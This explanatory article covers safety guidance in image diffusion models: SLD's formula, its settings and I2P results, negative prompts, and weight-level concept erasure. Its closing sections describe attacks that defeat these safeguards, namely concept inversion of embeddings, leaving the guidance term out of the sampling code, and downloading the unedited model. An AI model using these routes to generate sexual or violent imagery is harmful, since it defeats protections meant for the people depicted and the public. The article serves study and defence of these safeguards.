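# Attacks on safety guidance in image-generating diffusion models

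## How diffusion models generate images and how they are made safer

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, which its developers released publicly in 2022. It learned from billions of captioned web images, some of them sexual or violent, and it can produce such images too, sometimes from prompts that never mention this content. Safety guidance is one way to prevent this without retraining the model. During generation, it adds a term to the model's estimate of the noise that pushes the image away from a described unwanted concept. Attackers can search for an input that counteracts the term's effect on this estimate.

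### From noise to image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which required so much computation that training the most powerful ones often took hundreds of GPU days. The new design instead runs diffusion on compressed versions of images, called latents. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, a coarser grid of numbers that keeps the content of the picture and drops detail the eye would miss. A decoder $D$ turns latents back into images, so that $D(\mathcal{E}(x)) \approx x$. When the model generates an image, the decoder runs only once, after diffusion is finished.

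To train the network, one takes the latent of a training image, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in a matching amount of random noise $\epsilon$, which gives a noisy latent $z_t$. The network receives $z_t$, the step number and an encoded version $c$ of the caption, and it outputs a noise prediction, its estimate of the noise in that latent. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

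$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\epsilon_\theta$ for its prediction, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over images, captions, noise samples and steps. The loss has no term for what a picture should contain. A caption lowers the error only if it helps the network tell picture from noise, so the network learns to associate "garbage truck" with the look of garbage trucks, and other words with violent scenes, in the same way.

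To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise. It uses the trained network to predict the noise, subtracts part of that prediction, and repeats with the slightly cleaner latent. Predicting the picture from pure noise in a single step would be far too hard, so generation takes many small steps, typically around 50 according to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known form of safety guidance. Early steps determine the overall composition and later ones the fine detail, so an intervention's effect depends on when it starts.

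The prompt takes a slightly roundabout route into this loop. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed dictionary. A lookup table then supplies an embedding for each token, the vector by which the model represents it. A text encoder combines these vectors into the conditioning $c$, and the denoising network reads $c$ through layers called cross-attention. In such a layer, the network computes a query $Q$ from each position in the latent, and a key $K$ and a value $V$ from each position in the encoded text. It then evaluates

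$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Positions whose queries match a key closely take in more of the corresponding value. The denoising network therefore never handles words, only vectors, and plenty of vectors correspond to no word at all.

### Classifier-free guidance

Generators of this type usually add a step that makes the image follow the prompt more strongly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the standard version, and the overview *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that adopted it. During training, the caption is sometimes blank, at random, so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation the program computes both predictions at every step and combines them. In the notation of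 Schramowski and colleagues, which leaves the step number $t$ implicit:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta(z_t, c_p) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

The symbols are:

- $z_t$, the noisy latent at step $t$
- $c_p$, the encoded prompt
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, the noise prediction without the prompt
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$, the noise prediction with it
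- $s_g$, the guidance scale, usually a number above 0 and up to 20
- $\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta$, the combined prediction that the program actually uses

Suppose a latent had just two numbers (real ones have thousands). The network predicts noise of (0.2, 0.5) without the prompt and (0.4, 0.4) with it. The difference, (0.2, −0.1), is the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction. At $s_g = 0$ the result is (0.2, 0.5), and the prompt has no effect. At $s_g = 1$ it is (0.4, 0.4), the plain prompted prediction. At $s_g = 3$ it is (0.2 + 0.6, 0.5 − 0.3) = (0.8, 0.2), well beyond both predictions. When $s_g$ is above 1, guidance therefore also moves the image away from what the model would have drawn without the prompt.

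Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prompted prediction minus $w$ times the unprompted one, so their $w$ of 2 is a scale $s_g$ of 3. The two conventions are easy to confuse when comparing settings across papers. They also measured the effect of stronger guidance and found that it improves individual images but makes the set of images less varied.

Safety methods can use the difference between two noise predictions as a direction, which the program can step along or against. The text that defines this direction doesn't have to come from the user.

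### Textual inversion

Because the model takes vectors as input, one can search for a useful vector directly instead of searching for words. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) did this for a harmless purpose in *An Image is Worth One Word*, to let people generate pictures of their own belongings. A skull-shaped mug or a teapot with an unusual colour pattern is hard to describe well enough for a model to reproduce it. Their method, textual inversion, uses three to five photographs of an object to find an embedding that makes the model generate it.

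The method adds a placeholder word $S_*$ to the dictionary and gives it an adjustable embedding $v$. It puts the placeholder into neutral sentences such as "A photo of $S_*$", adds noise to the latents of the photographs, and measures how well the model predicts that noise. The embedding it keeps is the one with the lowest error:

$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

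where $c(v)$ is the encoded sentence with $v$ in the placeholder's position. This is the training loss again with one change. In training, the weights $\theta$ move to reduce the error; in textual inversion the weights of both the denoising network and the text encoder stay frozen, and only the single vector $v$ moves. The result behaves like any other word. Gal and colleagues could ask for an oil painting of $S_*$, or for one learned object in the style of another, and a learned bowl could still hold food in the generated picture.

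Because textual inversion keeps the model frozen, it also interests people who test safeguards. If an embedding gets a supposedly safe model to draw a church that was meant to be erased from it, the weights were able to produce that church all along. Textual inversion used this way is called concept inversion.

### Where a safeguard can act

Developers have legal as well as reputational reasons to care about this. EU bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026). *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that the bans cover systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and whose provider lacks adequate safety measures. Developers can add safeguards at five points: the training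 data, the weights, the prompt, the sampling process (the denoising loop) and the finished image.

One way to make a diffusion model safer is to filter its training data. The first versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on images from LAION-5B, a web collection that labeled potentially inappropriate images, but the developers chose not to exclude them. They did filter sexual content before training version 2.0, and Schramowski and colleagues found that this reduced the biased associations with nudity they were studying but did not eliminate them. Filters miss some unwanted material, and removing the influence of anything discovered after training requires training again. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, give this as the main reason researchers turned to methods that work on a finished model. Schramowski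 and colleagues also advise against removing such material completely, because they argue that a model needs some representation of an unwanted concept before anyone can steer it away from that concept. This argument favors their own method, but it seems right.

Screening prompts takes little computation and catches openly inappropriate requests. But in a collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Schramowski and colleagues found that only 1.5% scored as toxic on Perspective, an automatic text rater. Perspective was built for online comments, not image requests, so this isn't a direct test of a word filter. Still, it suggests that most of the problem lies in prompts with no obviously bad words.

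A classifier can also inspect the finished image and withhold it. Stable Diffusion ships with such a safety checker, but it is a separate component that whoever runs the model can leave out. Schramowski and colleagues took prompts whose images the checker blocks and tried them on lexica.art, a public site that had recently added image generation. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

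Weight-level erasure changes the model's parameters so that it no longer produces a concept when asked. One example is Erased Stable Diffusion, by Gandikota and colleagues, which Pham and colleagues describe in terms of the guidance arithmetic above. The original model supplies a training target, and the edited model learns to output it whenever the concept's name $c$ appears:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \eta\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

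where $\eta$ sets the strength. With the two-number latent from before and $\eta = 1$, the target is (0.0, 0.6), which lies on the opposite side of the unprompted prediction from where the word used to lead. In effect this is guidance with the sign reversed, and training then fixes it in the weights. Unified Concept Editing, from the same group, skips the training and solves directly for new cross-attention weights. These change the keys and values that belong to the targeted words and disturb a chosen set of other concepts as little as possible. Part of the appeal of both is that the published model is itself the safer one, with no additional step for a user to omit.

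Inference-time guidance changes the denoising loop but not the model's weights. The simplest form is the negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with a description of the unwanted concept. Guidance then pushes the image away from that concept instead of from the unprompted prediction. Safe latent diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues first released in 2022, keeps the empty prompt and adds a separate safety term, built from a third noise prediction for the unwanted concept. The operator can rewrite the description in plain language or adjust the strength without training anything. However, the underlying model can still generate everything it could before, and someone with sufficient access to it can evade the guidance. Pham and colleagues cite this evasion as the reason later work moved towards editing weights.

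### How researchers measure success

Comparing these safeguards requires a set of prompts and an automatic way to judge thousands of images. The usual prompt set for sexual and violent content is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with SLD. They searched lexica.art, which stores prompts that real users gave to Stable Diffusion, for 26 keywords and phrases and took up to 250 results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Each prompt comes with the random seed and settings needed to reproduce its image. Automatic classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from these prompts without a safeguard. Ordinary users wrote the prompts without trying to defeat a defence, so a low rate of flagged images on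 I2P is much stronger evidence that a safeguard works in everyday use than that it can withstand a determined attacker.

Researchers mostly judge the images with two classifiers, NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, and Q16, which detects a much wider range of inappropriate content. Schramowski and colleagues counted an image as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it, which catches more real cases but also combines the false positives of both. Q16 in particular flags a fair number of harmless images. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that the false positive rate was roughly the rate that remained under the strongest SLD setting, about 9% overall. (Their text at one point calls these errors false negatives, but the context makes clear that they mean harmless images wrongly flagged.) A measured rate of 9% could therefore mean that almost none of the images are harmful. If the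 classifiers caught every harmful image and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest, the 39% measured for the undefended model would correspond to a true rate of about 33%.

Papers also use different counting rules. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and, with NudeNet, counted only exposed genitalia. Pham and colleagues generated one image per prompt from the same undefended model, used NudeNet alone, and found exposed body parts in 382 of 4,703 images, or 8%. Neither paper's figure is wrong, but the two can't be compared directly.

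Erasure is easier to test on everyday objects, because people disagree far less about whether a picture shows a parachute. Pham and colleagues used ten classes from Imagenette, a small set of easily recognised objects, and ran a standard image classifier (a ResNet-50) on 500 generated images per class, counting only its top prediction. On images from the unmodified model, the classifier recognised 99.3% of French horns and 79.6% of churches, but only 6.4% of cassette players. A drop to zero for cassette players is therefore very weak evidence that an erasure method works, and an attack that brings the rate back to 6% has restored almost all of the original rate. Artistic style is harder to score automatically, so they asked 50 people to rate how closely a generated image matched real works by the same artist.

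Papers usually report attack results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a classifier finds the unwanted concept in the generated image. Classifier errors distort this rate. If the classifier has a false positive rate of 9%, an attack that produced only harmless images would still have a success rate of 9%. A classifier that misses real cases makes a defence look stronger than it is. The success rate is most informative alongside the same classifier's results for the model with no safeguard and for the defended model before the attack.

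## The guidance term in safe latent diffusion

Classifier-free guidance uses two noise predictions. Safe latent diffusion (SLD) adds a third, which it uses to push the image away from an unwanted concept. Schramowski and colleagues wanted this push to remove the unwanted content without changing the rest of the image, and most of the complications in their formula come from that aim.

### Three noise predictions

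Suppose an operator wants street scenes without bicycles, and a user asks for a rainy street in Amsterdam. At each step the program runs the network on the same noisy latent under three conditions, which give three predictions:

- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, without any text
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p)$, with the user's prompt
- $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)$, with the operator's description $S$ of what to avoid, here "bicycle"

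The difference $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$ is the direction in which the word "bicycle" shifts the prediction. SLD scales this difference and subtracts it inside the guidance formula:

$$\bar{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma\right)$$

$$\gamma = \mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right)$$

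Here $\gamma$ is the safety term. The factor $\mu$ contains one number for each element of the latent, which sets how strongly SLD corrects that element. Because $\gamma$ is inside the bracket, the guidance scale $s_g$ multiplies it too. At a scale of 7.5, a full correction moves the prediction by 7.5 times the shift that the unwanted concept would cause.

By default, $S$ is a list of 20 terms, including hate, theft, vandalism and weapons. Schramowski and colleagues based the list on the content policies of services such as DALL-E. The text encoder processes the list as a single description, so one prediction covers all the terms. This third prediction increases the computation per step by about half compared with ordinary guidance.

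### The threshold and the scale

The grid $\mu$ determines where SLD intervenes:

$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min(1, |\phi|) & \text{where } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\phi = s_S\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\right)$$

For each element, the program subtracts the prediction for the unwanted concept from the prediction for the prompt. It corrects the element only if the result is below the threshold $\lambda$. Schramowski and colleagues intended this test to pick out the elements in which the prompt would lead towards the unwanted concept.

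The safety guidance scale $s_S$ then sets the size of the correction, up to a limit of 1. Its values are in the hundreds or thousands, so a small difference between the two predictions is enough for $|\phi|$ to reach the limit. At $s_S = 1000$, the difference only has to be 0.001. In practice, $\mu$ therefore gives nearly every element either the full correction or none.

The exception is an element where the two predictions are almost equal, because the scale there drops towards zero. Yu and Moon (2025), who propose a rival method in *SP-Guard*, object that an element that closely matches the unwanted concept should get more guidance, not less. They are right about the formula, but with $s_S$ this large, the drop affects only a very narrow range of differences between the predictions.

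Take a single element with a prediction of 0.10 without a prompt, 0.30 with the user's prompt and 0.50 for the unwanted concept. Let the guidance scale be 7.5, the threshold 0.01 and $s_S$ 1000. Classifier-free guidance alone gives

$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.30 - 0.10) = 1.60$$

For SLD, the program first computes 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. This is below 0.01, so the element qualifies for correction. The raw scale is $|\phi| = 200$, which the program clips to 1. The safety term is then 1 × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.40, and the guided prediction becomes

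$$0.10 + 7.5\,(0.30 - 0.10 - 0.40) = -1.40$$

The prompt alone would have moved this element up, in the same direction as the unwanted concept. With the safety term it moves down.

The results are less neat for other elements. The table shows the calculation for the element above and three others, without momentum (a further term, explained below). The last column uses a threshold of 1.0, the value in SLD's strongest setting.

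| No prompt | User's prompt | Unwanted concept | Prompt minus concept | Without SLD | SLD, threshold 0.01 | SLD, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.60 | −1.40 | −1.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 1.60 |
| −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.50 | 0.20 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 1.40 |
| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.50 | −0.80 | −2.90 | −5.90 | −5.90 |

In the second row, the prompt shifts the prediction towards the concept, and further than the concept itself does. The difference is +0.20, above the threshold of 0.01, so SLD makes no correction. The third row repeats the first with every sign reversed. The prompt still shifts the prediction towards the concept, but the test depends on the sign of the difference and not just its size, so SLD doesn't correct this element either. In the fourth row, the prompt already shifts the prediction away from the concept, and SLD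 pushes it another 3.00 in that direction.

So the threshold is only a rough test of whether an element leads towards the unwanted concept. Yu and Moon make a related complaint that the condition lets SLD apply guidance to regions that have little to do with the concept. The method still works because a latent has thousands of elements and SLD only needs to move enough of them.

### A misprint in the published formula

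The formula above uses $\min(1, |\phi|)$, but the one Schramowski and colleagues published uses $\max(1, |\phi|)$. The maximum also appears in the conference version and in the appendix's pseudo-code. However, their explanation only makes sense with a minimum. They write that they clip the scale to avoid image artifacts, and that raising $s_S$ would merely increase the number of values set to 1. With a maximum, every corrected element would have a scale of at least 1, with no upper limit.

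Published code uses the minimum. The paper directs readers to an implementation in Hugging Face's open-source library Diffusers. A version adapted for another software framework, whose source code appears in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, caps the scale at 1.0. Yu and Moon also restate the formula with a minimum. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes SLD's scale as always smaller than the initial guidance scale, which is consistent with a cap but not a floor.

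The "max" in the printed formula is almost certainly a misprint. With it, the scale for the first element in the table would be 200 instead of 1, and its guided prediction would be −598.4 instead of −1.40. Predictions of that size would wreck the image. The pseudo-code is weak evidence for "max", since it also omits the unprompted prediction that should come first in the guidance formula. MindSpore Lab's code is a third-party implementation, so it can't prove which version produced the published results.

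### Warm-up and momentum

The early denoising steps set the composition, so a strong correction at the first step could replace the scene with a different one. SLD therefore has a warm-up period, the first $\delta$ steps, during which it calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it. A longer warm-up preserves the composition, and SLD then changes only finer details. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of 5 to 20 steps, and never more than half of the total.

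The drawback is that unwanted content may already fill much of the image when the correction starts. Momentum compensates for this. The program keeps a running average $\nu_t$ of past safety terms, starting from zero, and adds part of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\right) + s_m \nu_t$$

$$\nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\,\gamma_t$$

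The momentum scale $s_m$ sets how much of the average to add, and $\beta_m$ sets how slowly the average changes. When SLD pushes an element in the same direction step after step, the correction to that element grows.

The first element in the table had a safety term of 0.40. Suppose the network made the same three predictions for it at every step, with $s_m = 0.5$ and $\beta_m = 0.7$. The term would be 0.40 at the first step, 0.46 at the second and 0.51 at the third, and it would approach 0.80. In general, when the predictions stay constant, the term approaches $1/(1 - s_m)$ times its original size. The cap of 1 on $\mu$ therefore doesn't limit the whole correction.

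The average also builds up during warm-up, so with seven warm-up steps, the first correction the program applied to this element would be about 0.67.

Because of momentum, the safety term at each step depends on an average accumulated over earlier steps, $\nu_t$, as well as on the current latent $z_t$ and the texts. An element can receive a correction even at a step where the threshold test excludes it, because the program adds $s_m \nu_t$ regardless of the test.

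### The four settings

People disagree about which images are acceptable, and Schramowski and colleagues give the example of a professional artist and a four-year-old child. They offer four settings:

| Setting | Warm-up steps $\delta$ | Safety scale $s_S$ | Threshold $\lambda$ | Momentum scale $s_m$ | $\beta_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Medium | 10 | 1000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
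| Strong | 7 | 2000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Max | 0 | 5000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The defaults in the Diffusers library are the Medium values, according to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, the documentation page for the method.

The values change gradually from Weak to Strong. Weak leaves the first 15 of about 50 steps unguided, has no momentum, and corrects an element only if the prompt's prediction is strictly lower than the concept's. Strong starts guidance about eight steps earlier, and its momentum can double a sustained correction.

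Max is a much bigger jump. Schramowski and colleagues recommend thresholds between 0 and 0.03, but Max uses 1.0, so an element goes uncorrected only if its prompted prediction exceeds the concept's by at least 1.0. Such a gap should be rare, because both predictions estimate the same noise from the same latent, and that noise has a standard deviation of only 1. Nearly every element therefore passes the test, including the second and third in the earlier table. With $s_S$ at 5000, any difference above 0.0002 also gets the full scale. Max has no warm-up, so the correction starts at the first step, before the composition is settled.

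Yu and Moon plotted where SLD applies guidance within an image and found that under Max it covered the whole picture. They also found that some images still contained similar unwanted content after Max had changed them a great deal. Max is better understood as steering the entire generation than as editing selected parts more strongly.

### The negative prompt

The negative prompt is a simpler relative of SLD and needs only two predictions, with the unwanted concept in place of the empty prompt:

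$$\tilde{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\right)$$

For the element with predictions of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50, this gives 0.50 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.50) = −1.00, not far from SLD's −1.40.

Schramowski and colleagues observed that Max often changes images about as much as a negative prompt does, and the algebra explains why. If $\mu$ is 1 for every element and there is no momentum, the unprompted predictions inside SLD's bracket cancel out, which leaves

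$$\bar{\epsilon}_\theta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s_g\left(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S)\right)$$

This has the same bracketed term as the negative prompt. The only difference is that SLD starts from the unprompted prediction, while the negative prompt starts from the prediction for the unwanted concept. So when SLD applies safety guidance to every element at every step, it is roughly a negative prompt with momentum. The milder settings differ mainly by leaving some elements and some steps without safety guidance.

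A negative prompt has no threshold or warm-up, so it always acts on the whole image from the first step. Schramowski and colleagues consider this lack of fine control its main disadvantage. They also object that users rely on negative prompts for ordinary purposes, such as keeping cars out of a landscape, and would lose the tool if the operator reserved it for safety. SLD uses a separate third prediction for safety, so the negative prompt remains available to users.

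### Results on I2P

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues tested all four settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts, or 47,030 per configuration. They used the default list of 20 terms for all seven content categories. The table shows the share of images that at least one of their two classifiers flagged, and two image-quality scores.

| Configuration | Inappropriate share | FID (lower is better) | CLIP distance (lower is better) |
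|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.39 | 14.43 | 0.75 |
| Negative prompt | 0.18 | – | – |
| Weak | 0.29 | 15.81 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.19 | 16.90 | 0.75 |
| Strong | 0.13 | 18.28 | 0.76 |
| Max | 0.09 | 18.76 | 0.76 |

Max cut the share of flagged images by more than three quarters overall. The share fell from 0.35 to 0.06 for sexual content, but only from 0.43 to 0.14 for violence.

The negative prompt reduced inappropriate content less than SLD's Strong and Max settings did, but much more than Weak. It did about as well as Medium, which did better in only one of the seven categories. Schramowski and colleagues' conclusion that a negative prompt reduces inappropriate content less than SLD does therefore holds only for Strong and Max.

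The classifiers' false positives make these figures harder to interpret. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false positive rate is about 9%, the share of images still flagged under Max. If that is right and the classifiers have no false negatives, the true shares would be about 22% for Weak, 11% for Medium, 4% for Strong, close to zero for Max and 10% for the negative prompt. But the reasoning is partly circular because they assume that most of the images flagged under Max are harmless, so the estimate can't also be evidence that Max removes nearly everything.

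Another estimate by Schramowski and colleagues suggests that some prompts remain difficult. If someone tried 25 I2P prompts, the expected share of flagged images for the worst prompt would be 96% without a safeguard, 72% under Strong and 60% under Max. Independent false positives at a rate of 9% would almost never flag six out of ten images from one prompt, even with 25 attempts. Either the classifiers repeatedly misjudge images from the same prompts, or a few prompts get through even the strongest setting. Schramowski and colleagues attribute much of this to the false positives and warn against using the measure with large numbers of prompts. Still, some prompts could fail most of the time even when the average is 9%.

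Yu and Moon repeated the I2P comparison on the same version of Stable Diffusion and averaged the results of four classifiers. The flagged share was 25.2% without a safeguard, 14.7% with the negative prompt, and 19.5%, 15.3%, 11.6% and 10.0% with SLD from Weak to Max. The absolute rates differ from the 2022 ones, as expected with different classifiers, but the order is the same. This is useful confirmation because Yu and Moon had no stake in SLD's success. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where Schramowski and colleagues measured 0.40 without SLD and 0.10 with Max.

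In their test for ethnic bias, SLD weakened the association between nationality and nudity without removing it. For each of 50 countries, they generated 100 images from a short prompt that named the country and didn't ask for nudity. Without guidance, NudeNet found explicit nudity in 35% of the images on average and in over 75% of those for Japan. The Strong setting lowered these figures to about 9% and 12%, but the countries with high rates before still tended to have the higher rates afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.52).

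### What happens to image quality

Schramowski and colleagues present mixed evidence for their claim that SLD has no adverse effect on overall image quality. They calculated FID, which measures the statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID rose with each stronger setting, by 30% in total. CLIP distance, which measures how poorly an image matches its caption, hardly changed.

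They argue that such scores don't always match what people prefer, so they ran a user study. For each setting, they generated 2,000 images from DrawBench, a standard set of test prompts, and paired each with the unguided model's image. Three crowdworkers judged every pair, choosing either image or answering that they were indifferent. Depending on the setting, 62% to 64% of judgments rated the SLD image as equal or better in quality, and 59% to 61% did so for matching the text.

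Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for SLD. The pooled figures don't show that, because they combine people who preferred the SLD image with people who had no preference, and random answers would score 67%. The separate figures show that as guidance got stronger, more people preferred the SLD images and fewer were indifferent, perhaps because the SLD images were more cheerful, with happy pets for instance. The study is decent evidence that SLD doesn't spoil harmless pictures in any obvious way.

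Yu and Moon found a much larger loss of image quality. In their test on COCO captions, FID rose from 19.4 without a safeguard to 20.7 with Weak and 33.9 with Max. The increase with Max was about 14 points, compared with about 4 in the original study. The baselines also differ, so the two set-ups weren't identical, and it isn't clear what accounts for the gap. Yu and Moon also had a reason to make SLD look worse, since they were promoting their own method. On present evidence, Weak and Medium reduce quality modestly, while the effect of Max is uncertain and possibly large.

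They also measured how much each method changed the original image, using LPIPS, a score of perceptual difference. On the I2P prompts, the negative prompt and Strong both scored 0.45, and Medium scored 0.34. Compared with the negative prompt, Medium removed about as much unwanted content and changed the images less, while Strong removed more and changed them as much. This is a better argument for SLD than the 2022 comparison of flagged shares because it shows some benefit from choosing where and when to intervene.

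### Why the model keeps its knowledge of unwanted content

The formula shows why Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all inappropriate material from the training data. If a network had never learned what bicycles look like, the shift that the word "bicycle" causes in its noise prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$, would be close to zero or point in an irrelevant direction, and subtracting it would do nothing useful. They took the idea partly from earlier work by other researchers, who used what language models had learned about toxicity to make the models' text less toxic.

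Schramowski and colleagues found that SLD still worked on Stable Diffusion 2.0, even though its developers had filtered sexual images from the model's training data, but not from the text encoder's. Under the Max setting, the share of images flagged in the sexual category fell from 0.29 to 0.05, slightly below the 0.06 that the same setting reached on version 1.4. Filtering with guidance did at least as well as guidance alone, and they suggest combining the two.

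*Safe Latent Diffusion* acknowledges that, because the model keeps its knowledge of unwanted content, reversing the sign of the guidance term steers images towards that content. The paper also recognises that an operator could use the technique for censorship, since $S$ can describe anything the model has learned to draw, and it urges anyone who deploys SLD to disclose what it suppresses. The Diffusers version does part of this by returning the text of the active safety concept with every image.

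## What the attacker is assumed to have, and what a successful attack shows

A claim that an attack defeats a safeguard depends on what the attacker can see and do, which security researchers call the threat model. Pham and colleagues tested concept inversion on SLD, on the negative prompt and on five methods that edit weights. They made the same five assumptions throughout. The attacker:

- has the model's weights and its other components
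- knows which defence protects the model
- has example images of the concept, for instance from a search engine
- has a moderate amount of computing power
- cannot change the weights

The demanding assumptions are that the attacker has access to the weights and knows the defence. To improve an embedding, the attacker has to calculate how a small change in it would alter the noise prediction, which requires the weights. An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the optimisation. This matters for guidance because ordinary textual inversion didn't get past SLD or the negative prompt. The images and computing power are easy to get. Pham and colleagues used at most 30 images for an art style or an object, and usually a single data-centre GPU.

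Pham and colleagues ruled out changes to the weights because an attacker who could make them could train the concept back in. The experiment would then measure how easily a model relearns a concept instead of whether the defence works on the model as it stands. They describe the resulting scenario as "closer to the white-box setting", where the attacker can see the whole system, and concede that this limits its practicality.

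### Leaving the guidance out

Forbidding attackers to change the weights blocks the obvious shortcut against weight-level erasure, but not against safety guidance. Guidance is part of the sampling code, so whoever runs the software can remove it without changing the weights. In SLD's formula, setting the safety scale $s_S$ to zero makes $\phi$, and therefore $\mu$, zero. The momentum average starts at zero and stays there, so only ordinary classifier-free guidance remains. Schramowski and colleagues note that their settings "can be easily adapted". In Hugging Face's Diffusers library, SLD is a separate pipeline that an operator has to choose. The documentation now marks it as deprecated, which means that people can still use it but Hugging Face no longer tests it.

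Pham and colleagues cite a 2022 Reddit tutorial on removing Stable Diffusion's "safety filter" as evidence that users can evade guidance. That filter is probably the separate image checker, but someone running the model on their own computer can also delete the guidance term, so they have no reason to optimise an embedding against it. Pham and colleagues' test of SLD therefore needs a sixth assumption, which their list omits, that the attacker leaves the guidance on.

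Weight-level erasure has a similar problem when the original model is public. Anyone can download the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of attacking an edited copy. For people who run the model themselves, erasure can block a concept only if they can't get the original.

The test is still useful, even though the objection is right about attackers on their own machines. An embedding that overcomes the safety term does so regardless of who found it or how. Before release, a developer has every advantage in searching for such embeddings and should use them all to find out whether any exist.

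Pham and colleagues describe what such a test is meant to detect in terms of $P_\theta(x \mid y)$, the probability that the model produces images $x$ of the concept given input $y$. They believe that existing defences lower this probability only for certain inputs, such as the concept's name and related phrases. They suggest lowering the marginal probability $P_\theta(x)$ instead, which averages over all inputs, although nobody can calculate it in practice.

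Even a very low average would be too weak a goal against an attacker. If one input in a million always produced the concept and the others never did, the average would be 0.000001, yet anyone who found that input would succeed every time. The relevant quantity is the worst case,

$$\max_y P(x \mid y)$$

where $P$ describes the whole defended system, including any safety term. Concept inversion gives a lower bound on this maximum, because the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst input the search has found.

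### Four levels of access

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts attacks by how much access they need to a model's internals. For safety guidance, it also matters whether the attacker controls the sampling code and what kind of input the system accepts.

| Access | Can the attacker leave the guidance out? | What a successful concept inversion shows |
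|---|---|---|
| Full control of the software | Yes | Some embedding overcomes the safety term, though the attacker had an easier way |
| A service that accepts learned embeddings | No | A practical attack, if the attacker has the same model or a close copy |
| Text prompts only | No | The safety term has gaps, but perhaps no text reaches them |
| Text prompts with limited queries | No | The same, with no information about how many attempts an attacker would need |

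The assumptions are most realistic for a hosted service that runs a public model with guidance and lets users upload embeddings, for instance to make pictures of their own pets. The user can't change the denoising loop but can submit any vector. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, tests learned embeddings separately from text prompts. In the white-box case, the attacker optimises the embedding on the erased model. In the black-box case, the attacker optimises it on a standard model with the same architecture and then uses it on the erased one.

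Weight-level erasure changes the target's weights, so this substitute is never quite the same as the target. With guidance, it can be nearly exact. The weights and the code for SLD are public, so the attacker has to guess only the operator's settings and description of unwanted content. The disclosure that Schramowski and colleagues recommend, for good reasons, would also help an attacker build an accurate copy.

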